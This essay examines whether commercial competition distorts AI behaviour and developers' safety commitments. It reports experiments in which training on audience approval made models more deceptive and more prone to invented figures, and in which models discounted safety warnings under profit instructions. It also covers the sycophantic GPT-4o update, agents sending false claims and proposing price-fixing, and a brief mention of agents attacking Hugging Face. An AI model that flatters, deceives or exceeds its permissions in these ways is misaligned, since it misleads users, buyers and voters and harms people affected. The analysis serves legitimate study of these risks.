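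Llama's posts are the clearest exception. After training, they got more likes and contained fewer invented figures. They still contained invented figures more often than the trained Qwen's posts, so the choice of model mattered more here than the training did.

El and Zou found more exceptions when they repeated the experiment with an audience described only by demographics such as age, education and income. Populist language increased by 19 percent on average, compared with 10 percent for the first audience, and deceptive sales pitches became more common. But invented figures in campaign speeches didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. On social media, invented figures fell in three of the four combinations of model and method. El and Zou kept the original headline pairs when the paper appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, in 2026.

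### How an audience can make a model less truthful

Rejection fine-tuning minimises −log π(m | a), where π(m | a) is the probability that the model writes the winning message m when given the source text a. This expression does not depend on whether m is true. The characters saw only the two messages, so they could not check them against the source text.

Suppose a share q of the model's messages are false, and a false message beats a true one with probability w. Two independent drafts are both false with probability q², and exactly one is false with probability 2q(1 − q), so the share of winners that are false is q² + 2q(1 − q)w. If w is one half, this equals q, and copying the winners makes the model neither more nor less honest. If w is higher, false messages become more common. If 2.28 percent of sales pitches are false, as with Llama, false pitches would need to beat true ones 57 percent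 of the time to make up 2.6 percent of the winners.

This arithmetic can't explain Qwen's posts. Even if posts with invented figures had won every contest against posts without them, they would have made up only 3.3 percent of the winners. After training, 4.0 percent of Qwen's posts contained invented figures with rejection fine-tuning, and 4.8 percent did with text feedback. Qwen must therefore have learned something broader than how to copy the winners.

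In one of El and Zou's examples, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan. The untrained model's post gave no number, the post after rejection fine-tuning correctly gave 78, and the post after text feedback gave 80. Perhaps the audience liked posts with concrete figures, most of them accurate, and the model learned to include figures without learning to get them right. If so, the training would have produced more false claims even if the audience never rewarded one.

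Another possibility is that retraining made the models less careful, whatever the audience preferred. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) compared models trained on text from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with models trained on the same amount of text from Reddit. Truthfulness declined by a similar amount in both, so the unusual source didn't cause the decline. El and Zou trained their models on the models' own messages, which makes such a decline less likely, but they report no comparable control, such as a second set of models trained on winners picked by coin toss. Without one, we can't tell how much of the increase came from the audience's choices.

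### Selection without intent

The 2023 overview of catastrophic risks described how a rule like "don't get caught" could spread among AI systems without anyone choosing it. Its lead author, Dan Hendrycks, made the more general argument that year in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argued that natural selection can occur without genes or living things, as long as there is variation, later versions retain traits of earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems meet all three conditions because developers produce many versions, build new ones from old ones, and expand the use of those that succeed.

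El and Zou's experiment is a small version of this process, with two variants per round and an audience that decides which one to copy. It supports the argument's claim about intent, because several kinds of dishonesty increased even though the models were instructed to be honest.

Language Log's post goes too far in claiming that evolutionary forces apply to AI agents in exactly the same way as to people. Developers make most changes to a model for a reason and can test the results before release, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they are useful. Developers can also go back to an earlier version, which a species cannot do. And companies decide which of today's commercial models to copy, since the models don't reproduce by themselves.

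Dog breeding is a closer comparison than evolution. Breeders who selected for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. They did not have to intend any harm for this to happen, but they did have to keep choosing dogs by appearance, and they could have stopped at any time. Developers can likewise stop selecting for a harmful trait if they notice it and are willing to give up any benefits that come with it. The comparison with evolution becomes more accurate as developers rely on automated measures of popularity to choose between models, because then nobody is looking at the other traits.

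### Profit without a rival

El and Zou's experiment doesn't isolate competition, which they describe as their subject, because both messages in each training pair came from the same model. A monopolist choosing between two drafts of its own advertisement would collect the same data and could train the same model. The experiment also has no condition in which all sellers must follow the same rule, so it can't measure distortion.

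*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) shows that a commercial aim can make models more likely to discount warnings, even without a rival. Eight models from different developers acted as financial assistants at a fictional manufacturer. They read a document with an ambiguous warning, such as a run of workplace accidents that a manager had explained away. Some prompts also told them to maximise the company's profitability. Across 3,600 trials, this instruction made the models 6.8 percentage points more likely to accept the reassuring explanation. It also reduced the rate at which they recommended informing the board from 74.4 to 60.5 percent.

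None of So's scenarios involved a competitor. The effect also varied greatly between models. It exceeded 15 points for OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini but was near zero for the Claude, Gemini and Qwen models. In a follow-up with four models, instructions to maximise growth or efficiency had effects of about the same size, while an instruction to prioritise safety had almost none. An instruction to pursue both profit and safety still shifted judgments by 6.4 points, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. Because So changed only the models' instructions, his results concern how a company uses a system, not the goals the system acquired in training.

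*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses in 20 simulated years. The agents used 13 frontier models and had instructions to operate profitably but no guidance on conduct. An AI classifier labelled 12.6 percent of the emails as misaligned, mostly because they contained false factual claims. The more capable models were no more likely to send such emails.

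Li and colleagues found that the odds of a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high after the sender had received one from the other agent, and 1.58 times as high when the sender was low on stock. People in Fernández Domingos and Han's race game also tended to answer unsafe choices with unsafe ones. But Li and colleagues report only associations, and they did not compare these agents with the same agents trading without competition. Their misaligned category includes proposals to fix prices, such as one from an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 that suggested $3.00 for water. Price-fixing harms customers by reducing competition, so those emails count against the view that more rivalry always makes matters worse.

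### The flattering GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a tendency to seek a person's approval at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

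OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to a combination of changes to training. Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its answers with several reward signals, which may cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI had admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

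This is close to El and Zou's mechanism, with real users in place of Dorothy. The main difference is that OpenAI's training also included signals for truth and safety. Approval still changed the model's behaviour because it was given too much weight.

The update also did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users liked it in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. Some expert testers thought that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead, a decision it later called wrong.

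In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), employees give a less forgiving account of the update, which OpenAI's staff knew as HH. Four employees said that A/B testers had been more likely to return to it daily, a measure that the product team valued. OpenAI wrote in its post that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss it. If they are right, OpenAI noticed the warning but gave it less weight than the usage figures.

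OpenAI replaced HH with the March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The cases don't show how many crises would have happened anyway, and they cover a much longer period than the few days HH was available. A month-long study by OpenAI and MIT with 981 people found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, because distress might lead people to use a chatbot more, but it suggests that whether people come back each day is a poor measure of whether a chatbot is good for them.

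It is unclear how much rivalry contributed to the April episode. OpenAI doesn't mention competitors in either of its posts, and a monopolist could have made the same mistake with the same user feedback. Anthropic, a competitor in the same market, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so competition didn't make it impossible to have one. The episode is good evidence that user approval can distort a model's behaviour in ordinary commercial training, but much weaker evidence that competition caused the distortion.

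### Engagement targets since then

The evidence about rivalry is better for the months that followed. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and, according to outside researchers, handled mental health crises better. Many users found it cold. Altman soon announced that paying subscribers could keep GPT-4o and that OpenAI would watch usage before deciding for how long (post reproduced in Willison, 2025).

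Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo whose goals included 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, which Low (2025) reproduces on his blog, Altman's memo called for "better use of user signals", meaning data on which answers people prefer. OpenAI was therefore returning to the kind of signal that had contributed to the trouble in April.

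The Journal's report also describes how OpenAI had used such data for GPT-4o. According to a passage quoted in ziyunli's notes on *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. People liked the model more, but early versions that relied heavily on this training improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning.

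The Decoder, citing a report by The Information, adds that engagement measures were taking precedence in the final stage of training, and that ChatGPT had begun ending its answers with several follow-up suggestions. The Information links a slowdown in ChatGPT's growth to GPT-5's colder personality and disappointing gains in capability. Growth recovered after two updates that made the model warmer and better at workplace tasks, so it isn't clear how much the warmth contributed.

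The sequence of events fits the claim fairly well. OpenAI made its model safer, usage fell short of expectations, managers cited competitors, and the next models were warmer. But warmth is not the same as sycophancy, and some users had asked for a warmer model. We also don't know whether OpenAI would have kept the colder model if its competitors had been unable to offer a warmer one. Still, the Code Orange message makes it likely that rivalry added to the pressure.

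### Advertising in ChatGPT

Competition delayed advertising in ChatGPT, at least briefly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman told staff to postpone work on ads while they improved the chatbot. OpenAI launched ads in February 2026. By October, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ads appear only on the free plan and the cheaper of the paid plans, and by September they were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) notes.

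Advertisers might influence the chatbot's answers, although OpenAI denies that they do, as *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports. The system's design gives the denial some support, because a separate process turns a conversation into search queries, finds matching ads and holds an auction. OpenAI's engineers also describe showing no ad as "an ordinary, successful outcome", according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*. If OpenAI keeps clicks and purchases out of the rewards that train the chatbot, advertisers have no direct way to shape its answers. Outsiders can't easily verify whether OpenAI does this, because they don't see the rewards.

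Ads could still change the model indirectly, since OpenAI can show more of them if people use the chatbot more. OpenAI says it doesn't show ads in conversations where users seem emotionally vulnerable, so it earns nothing directly from the most worrying conversations. But it still benefits if those users return for conversations where it can show ads, such as ones about shopping.

The closest match to El and Zou's sales experiment is the Sponsored Business Agent, a chatbot that represents a company inside ChatGPT. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads New Call-To-Actions, Business Agents Expand, More Audience Metrics & More* describes its expansion outside the United States. In most ChatGPT ad campaigns, advertisers already pay by the click or aim for outcomes such as purchases, according to Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem*. A company that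 retrained its agent on conversations that ended in a sale would be doing rejection fine-tuning with real customers. The effect might be smaller than in the experiment, because real customers can return a product that doesn't match its description, which Dorothy couldn't.

### Do markets reward well-behaved models?

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition has made models safer. He says the pressure to release new models also gave developers a strong reason to build better tools for finding and correcting misbehaviour. His main example is Petri, an AI agent that puts another model through realistic scenarios and tries to provoke deception, sycophancy or sabotage. Over 2025, the misalignment scores Petri gave to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI fell substantially, even as the models became more capable.

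The trend is encouraging, but it doesn't show that competition caused it. Rinehart says xAI is an exception, though it faced the same competition. He quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, as welcoming "an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a score that developers can steadily improve. The GPT-4o update showed the danger in that approach, since it did well on the measures OpenAI was using but had a fault that none of them tested for. Rinehart accepts that the progress might not continue in much more capable models.

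His argument concerns developers' tools and doesn't mention customers. Another argument is that developers who neglect safety will lose business because customers will abandon badly behaved models. The withdrawal of HH supports this, because users complained at once and OpenAI acted within days. But some customers were attached to GPT-4o and wanted the more agreeable model back, which is evidence against it. Business buyers may be more demanding. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that Anthropic gained ground among them, but doesn't indicate that safety was the reason.

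Customer pressure depends on whether the person who chooses the system also suffers from its faults and can recognise them:

| Harm | Who chooses the system | Who bears the harm | Would the chooser notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that doesn't work | User or employer | The same | Usually, and soon |
| Flattery or dependence | User | User | Perhaps late, and may enjoy it |
| False claim in a sales pitch | Seller | Buyer | Through returns, complaints or lawsuits |
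| Invented figures in a campaign speech | Campaign | Voters | Only if someone exposes them |
| Dismissed warning about workplace safety | Employer | Workers | Often only after an accident |

In El and Zou's three tasks, the developer's customer is the seller, the campaign or the influencer, and the people misled are others. A campaign that wins votes with an invented statistic has no reason to complain about its model. Demand for reliable systems would therefore reduce the harms in the first row of the table much more than those in the last two, which the externality argument predicts competition will neglect.

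American law prohibits deceptive commercial practices by every seller, so an honest seller can hope that the authorities will punish a dishonest competitor. Political speech has much wider legal protection. OpenAI's fine-tuning service let El and Zou train GPT-4o-mini for the other two tasks but not for the election task. A campaign that is refused can still download Qwen or Llama and train it instead.

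## Anthropic's pledge to pause and the calls to slow down

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped the promise in February 2026, citing what its competitors might do. Nine months later it announced that it had postponed training its next model, although no competitor had agreed to wait. These decisions bear on the second and third steps of the claim, which concern whether safety puts a developer at a disadvantage and whether a developer will accept that disadvantage when no agreement binds its rivals.

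### The promise of 2023

Anthropic made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. The policy used if-then rules. If a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to introduce stricter protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic grouped these protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), describing ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and leaving the higher levels largely undefined. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly" required Anthropic to pause training temporarily whenever its models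 advanced faster than its ability to comply.

In its announcement of the 2026 revision, Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped the policy would force its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that other companies would copy it. It had also hoped that by the time the safeguards became too demanding for one company, governments would have seen the danger and would help impose them on everyone.

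*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic could always change the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But the author, who pushed for the revision and takes significant responsibility for it, concedes that people could easily get the impression that the pledge was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

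Anthropic had also loosened parts of the policy before 2026. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between comprehensive tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval left its teams too little time to improve the tests. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. In its changelog, Anthropic gave practical reasons for all three changes and mentioned no competitor. A company without rivals might well have made them too, since it could also find the rules burdensome, so not every retreat from a safety policy should be attributed to competition.

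### Version 3.0 and the "significant lead"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to do alone. An appendix lists the situations in which Anthropic still makes commitments that depend on its competitors. The promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines roughly as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

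| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a "significant lead" |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Delay until Anthropic at least matches their precautions |
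| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| A competitor is close behind and its safeguards are weak or unknown | None |

The last row, which isn't in the appendix, covers the case the other three leave out. That case is probably the most common, since Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

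Under the first commitment, Anthropic's caution lasts as long as its lead. This resembles the public-information case in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, where the leader becomes less safe as its lead shrinks. That doesn't make the policy unreasonable, because in the model no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Anthropic defends its policy with roughly the same argument.

Anthropic calls the difficulty a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore relaxed its pledge because of pressure it expected from competitors, before any of them had forced it to choose.

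Anthropic also said that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. It also said that the American government had turned its attention to competitiveness, and that no single company could put some of the safeguards in place alone. RAND, a research institute, had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

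A monopolist would face most of these problems too. A rule that bound every developer wouldn't make the tests clearer or the impossible security standard achievable. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports a further justification. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. Competition strengthens that incentive, because a company that pauses loses some months of revenue and, if it has rivals, may also lose its customers permanently.

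Anthropic lists what it will do alone and what it wants everyone to do, and comparing the two lists comes unusually close to directly measuring how much rivalry distorts its plans. The lists barely differ on known chemical and biological weapons, because Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard by itself. For novel weapons, it recommends protection that even well-funded attackers couldn't reliably defeat, but plans only to extend its existing safeguards to more uses and to advise policymakers. The gap is widest for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic thinks a developer should show that even a leading state couldn't use or steal such a model to cause a catastrophe, but its own plan is to do ambitious security research, record all its critical development work, test Claude's behaviour and publish reports, with no guarantee about the result.

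These gaps overstate the distortion to the extent that nobody could yet meet the higher standard. Anthropic can also recommend a rule without having to follow it, and might resist parts of its own list if a legislature tried to enact them. Still, the gaps widen as the safeguards become more expensive, as we would expect from the second step.

Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, rejects the excuse. He says in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that the companies created the race themselves by resisting attempts to turn their voluntary commitments into law. If he is right, the companies are partly responsible for the third step. The criticism applies less to Anthropic than to some of its competitors, because Amodei asked the Senate for a testing and auditing regime in 2023 and Anthropic backed transparency bills in three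 states. But a duty to disclose a risk is much weaker than a duty to pause, and Anthropic mostly asked only for transparency until June 2026.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's revision, OpenAI added a comparable escape clause to its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also undertakes to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

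OpenAI's exit clause is better than Anthropic's in that it depends on a release, which everyone can see. Anthropic's exit depends on what the company believes about its lead, and its appendix doesn't require it to announce when that belief changes, although it must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

The reasoning behind this clause applies better to some dangers than to others. If a competitor's chatbot already gives anyone instructions for a weapon, a second chatbot with the same fault adds little risk. A second system adds more risk if the danger is that it escapes its developer's control, because each system can fail independently. Such clauses may also work badly when several developers adopt them. Suppose one developer releases a poorly protected system, a second lowers its safeguards to just above that level, and a third does the same. Each has kept to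 its policy, but safeguards across the industry have fallen almost to the level of the least careful developer.

### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that these companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, with hard-to-predict effects on the speed of progress. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who counted 1,224 signatures in his post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, described the letter as a call for "being able" to pace the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, which did not require them to slow down.

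*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a statement by Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI that went further. He said that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He expected voluntary slowdowns to become common until the industry had "shared safety bars", meaning common standards for continuing. He wanted developers to slow down before an agreement existed, whereas Anthropic, in its revised policy, had treated the lack of one as a reason to keep going.

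Amodei published his first essay on September 12. He had two main reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concluded that companies had to slow the rate at which they improved their models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

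1. Each frontier developer admits independent evaluators, with access like an employee's, to check whether it follows the practices it claims to follow.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with other states, including China.

He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it well. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

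Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the development of frontier AI and promised that OpenAI, too, would admit evaluators. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the essay, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

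Musk's version would not address Amodei's main worry, because the withheld models could keep building their successors inside the company. It would also make progress harder for competitors to see, which undermines restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin, a former Treasury official, interprets the episode as a prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. He adds that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them another reason to keep up their speed. The replies fit his interpretation, since the firmest commitment in them was OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators, which reduces a company's privacy but need not slow its work.

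The American government did not provide the missing assurance. President Trump rejected a slowdown within days, and the White House Accord that followed on September 29 was voluntary. Amodei welcomed the accord because it recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but it set no limit on speed, so it doesn't slow the race in Gan's model.

### Competition law

Even developers that trusted one another might not be legally free to agree on a slower pace. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may postpone its own model, but two competitors that agree to postpone theirs are, like a cartel, giving customers less than competition would have, and giving it later.

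AI developers that agreed to limit their models' capabilities might not be able to defend the agreement in court on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule against competitive bidding. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would do cheap and dangerous work. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful, and AI developers would need a very similar argument.

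Courts have good reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to slow down. In 1969 the US government sued the country's big carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay the development of pollution controls, and the two sides settled. An agreement to slow down can delay a safeguard as easily as a hazard, and a court may find it hard to tell which one the companies intend to delay.

Amodei accepted that some useful coordination would be "legally challenging". According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he wanted a waiver from competition law so that developers could agree on limits. Agreements about measurement are probably legally safer, since a common scale doesn't restrict anyone's output. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* mentions that Anthropic has been working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on such a scale for the severity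 of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards.

A law that made every developer wait would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than agreeing among themselves to wait. The third step can therefore hold either because developers do not trust each other or because they are willing to cooperate but have no lawful way to do it.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

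On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced in his second essay that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. According to an Associated Press report, no particular incident had prompted the decision, and Anthropic would wait longer if it was still dissatisfied in January.

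Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the essay, says that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports that Amodei said these projects would recover some of the lost time, but far from all.

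Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security work during that time. The wait is meant to give human researchers time to study a new system before it helps to build the next one. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. He also proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, and a power for authorities to block models whose safeguards don't match their capabilities.

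The 14 days are between a sixth and a quarter of the wait Amodei wants the law to require. As with the two lists in the scaling policy, Anthropic will do alone only part of what it says everyone should do. The gap may narrow, since Amodei presents the trial as a first step. But a company that waits alone gives its competitors 14 days to catch up, an advantage they wouldn't get if a common rule made them wait too.

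Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay, and it would be half of a three-month lead. However, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on a software blog, points out that outsiders can't check the delay. They didn't see the original schedule and won't see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough, and which research counts as safety research during the 14 days. That boundary is hard to draw even in good faith, because a better method for finding a model's faults can also help to make a more capable model.

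Anthropic nevertheless seems to have postponed something. In a document filed on October 26, before it sold its shares, the company said it had recently delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. False statements in such a document carry legal risk, so this is fair evidence of a delay, but it can't show how long the company would otherwise have taken. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on November 9.

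Evaluators working inside Anthropic could check how fast it is developing its models. METR, which reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This acceleration came in the year that Anthropic's chief executive began to call for slowing down. METR's researchers attributed much of it to help from AI.

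In his commentary on the second essay, Zvi says that developers have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. If so, rivalry is obstructing one of its own proposed remedies, since an evaluator with full access could leak a developer's secrets to a competitor. Monitoring from outside cannot replace that access. The New Indian Express compares Amodei's proposed speed limit with the Soviet-American agreements on nuclear missiles, which satellites could count, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

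### Can a company afford to wait?

Anthropic's largest known act of restraint came earlier in 2026. Tech Trenches quotes an October post on X in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a good part of a lead of several months. If his account is accurate, the delay was much longer than six weeks, and for much of that time Anthropic was operating under a policy that had just weakened its duty to delay. The company later completed the largest initial public offering on record.

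However, a company in the lead can hold back at less risk than one struggling to keep up. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one. The Mythos delay therefore doesn't show what Anthropic would do if OpenAI caught up.

Some direct evidence for the trade-off comes from Anthropic's warning to investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents because investors may sue over an omission, so the warning doesn't show that the effect would be large. Anthropic had said in its announcement of version 3.0 that its ASL-3 safeguards came at a reasonable cost. The most natural reading may be that the present safeguards are affordable and that Anthropic fears the cost of the next ones.

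The stock market seemed to offer a clearer answer. On November 30, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent to close at $106.45. It is tempting to conclude that investors don't punish caution, or even that they reward it, but the price is poor evidence for either:

- Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month five weeks earlier, so most of this news was old.
- MSCI, a company that compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which obliged index funds to buy.
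- The essay contained good commercial news. Amodei wrote that Claude had sped up Anthropic's efforts to replace outside software with its own, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell.
- The price was moving a great deal anyway. Anthropic had sold the shares at $83. They fell to $73.85 on November 25 and were back at about $92 before the essay appeared.

In September, by contrast, AI stocks fell after the first essay. Investors may have feared an industry-wide slowdown more than a short wait at one company, but the fall had other possible causes, and neither price movement isolates the cost of restraint.

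### Rules that suit the leaders

Many critics suspect that the leading companies want regulation because it would hinder their competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established developers could bear the burden of Amodei's rules, and that new companies would fail. The economist George Stigler made the classic version of this argument in 1971, writing that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

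The details of Anthropic's proposals answer part of the charge. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the legislative framework that Anthropic published in June 2026. The framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These thresholds would exempt small start-ups but probably not a company rich enough to threaten Anthropic, so they do less to protect competition at the frontier.

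The 60-to-90-day wait would be a strange way to preserve a lead, because it would most restrict whoever had the newest model, and competitors could use the time to catch up. But it would also restrain a challenger hoping to jump ahead with a model unusually good at AI research. I suspect a leader confident of staying ahead would prefer no wait.

Karpf is willing to treat Amodei's motives as genuine, and his objection doesn't depend on them. He agrees that commercial incentives produce a race to the bottom, and asks why the companies in that race should set its pace. Amodei partly agrees, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. A rule can serve a company's interests and still reduce the danger, just as a law requiring smoke filters might suit the largest factory in town and still clean the air. The charge of self-interest is therefore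 a reason to let somebody else write the rule and to look closely at its exemptions.

Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei still opposes a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build such systems first. Zvi worries that mandatory tests and audits would change little unless someone had the power and the will to act on the results.

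### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that competition can also spread good practices, through recruitment as much as sales. He calls this the "race to the top". When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

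Other developers have copied Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's 2023 policy, and some companies introduced filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union later began to require such frameworks. Most recently, OpenAI promised to admit evaluators, soon after Anthropic made the same promise. These companies might have acted anyway, but the timing supports Amodei's account.

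Most of the practices that spread, however, required little sacrifice. A developer can publish a framework, filter questions about pathogens and give an evaluator access without falling months behind. The pledge to pause might have required a much larger sacrifice, and Anthropic itself abandoned it in its original form. Attracting recruits and customers who care about safety may fully make up for the burden of a filter, but for only a small part of the losses from a six-month delay.

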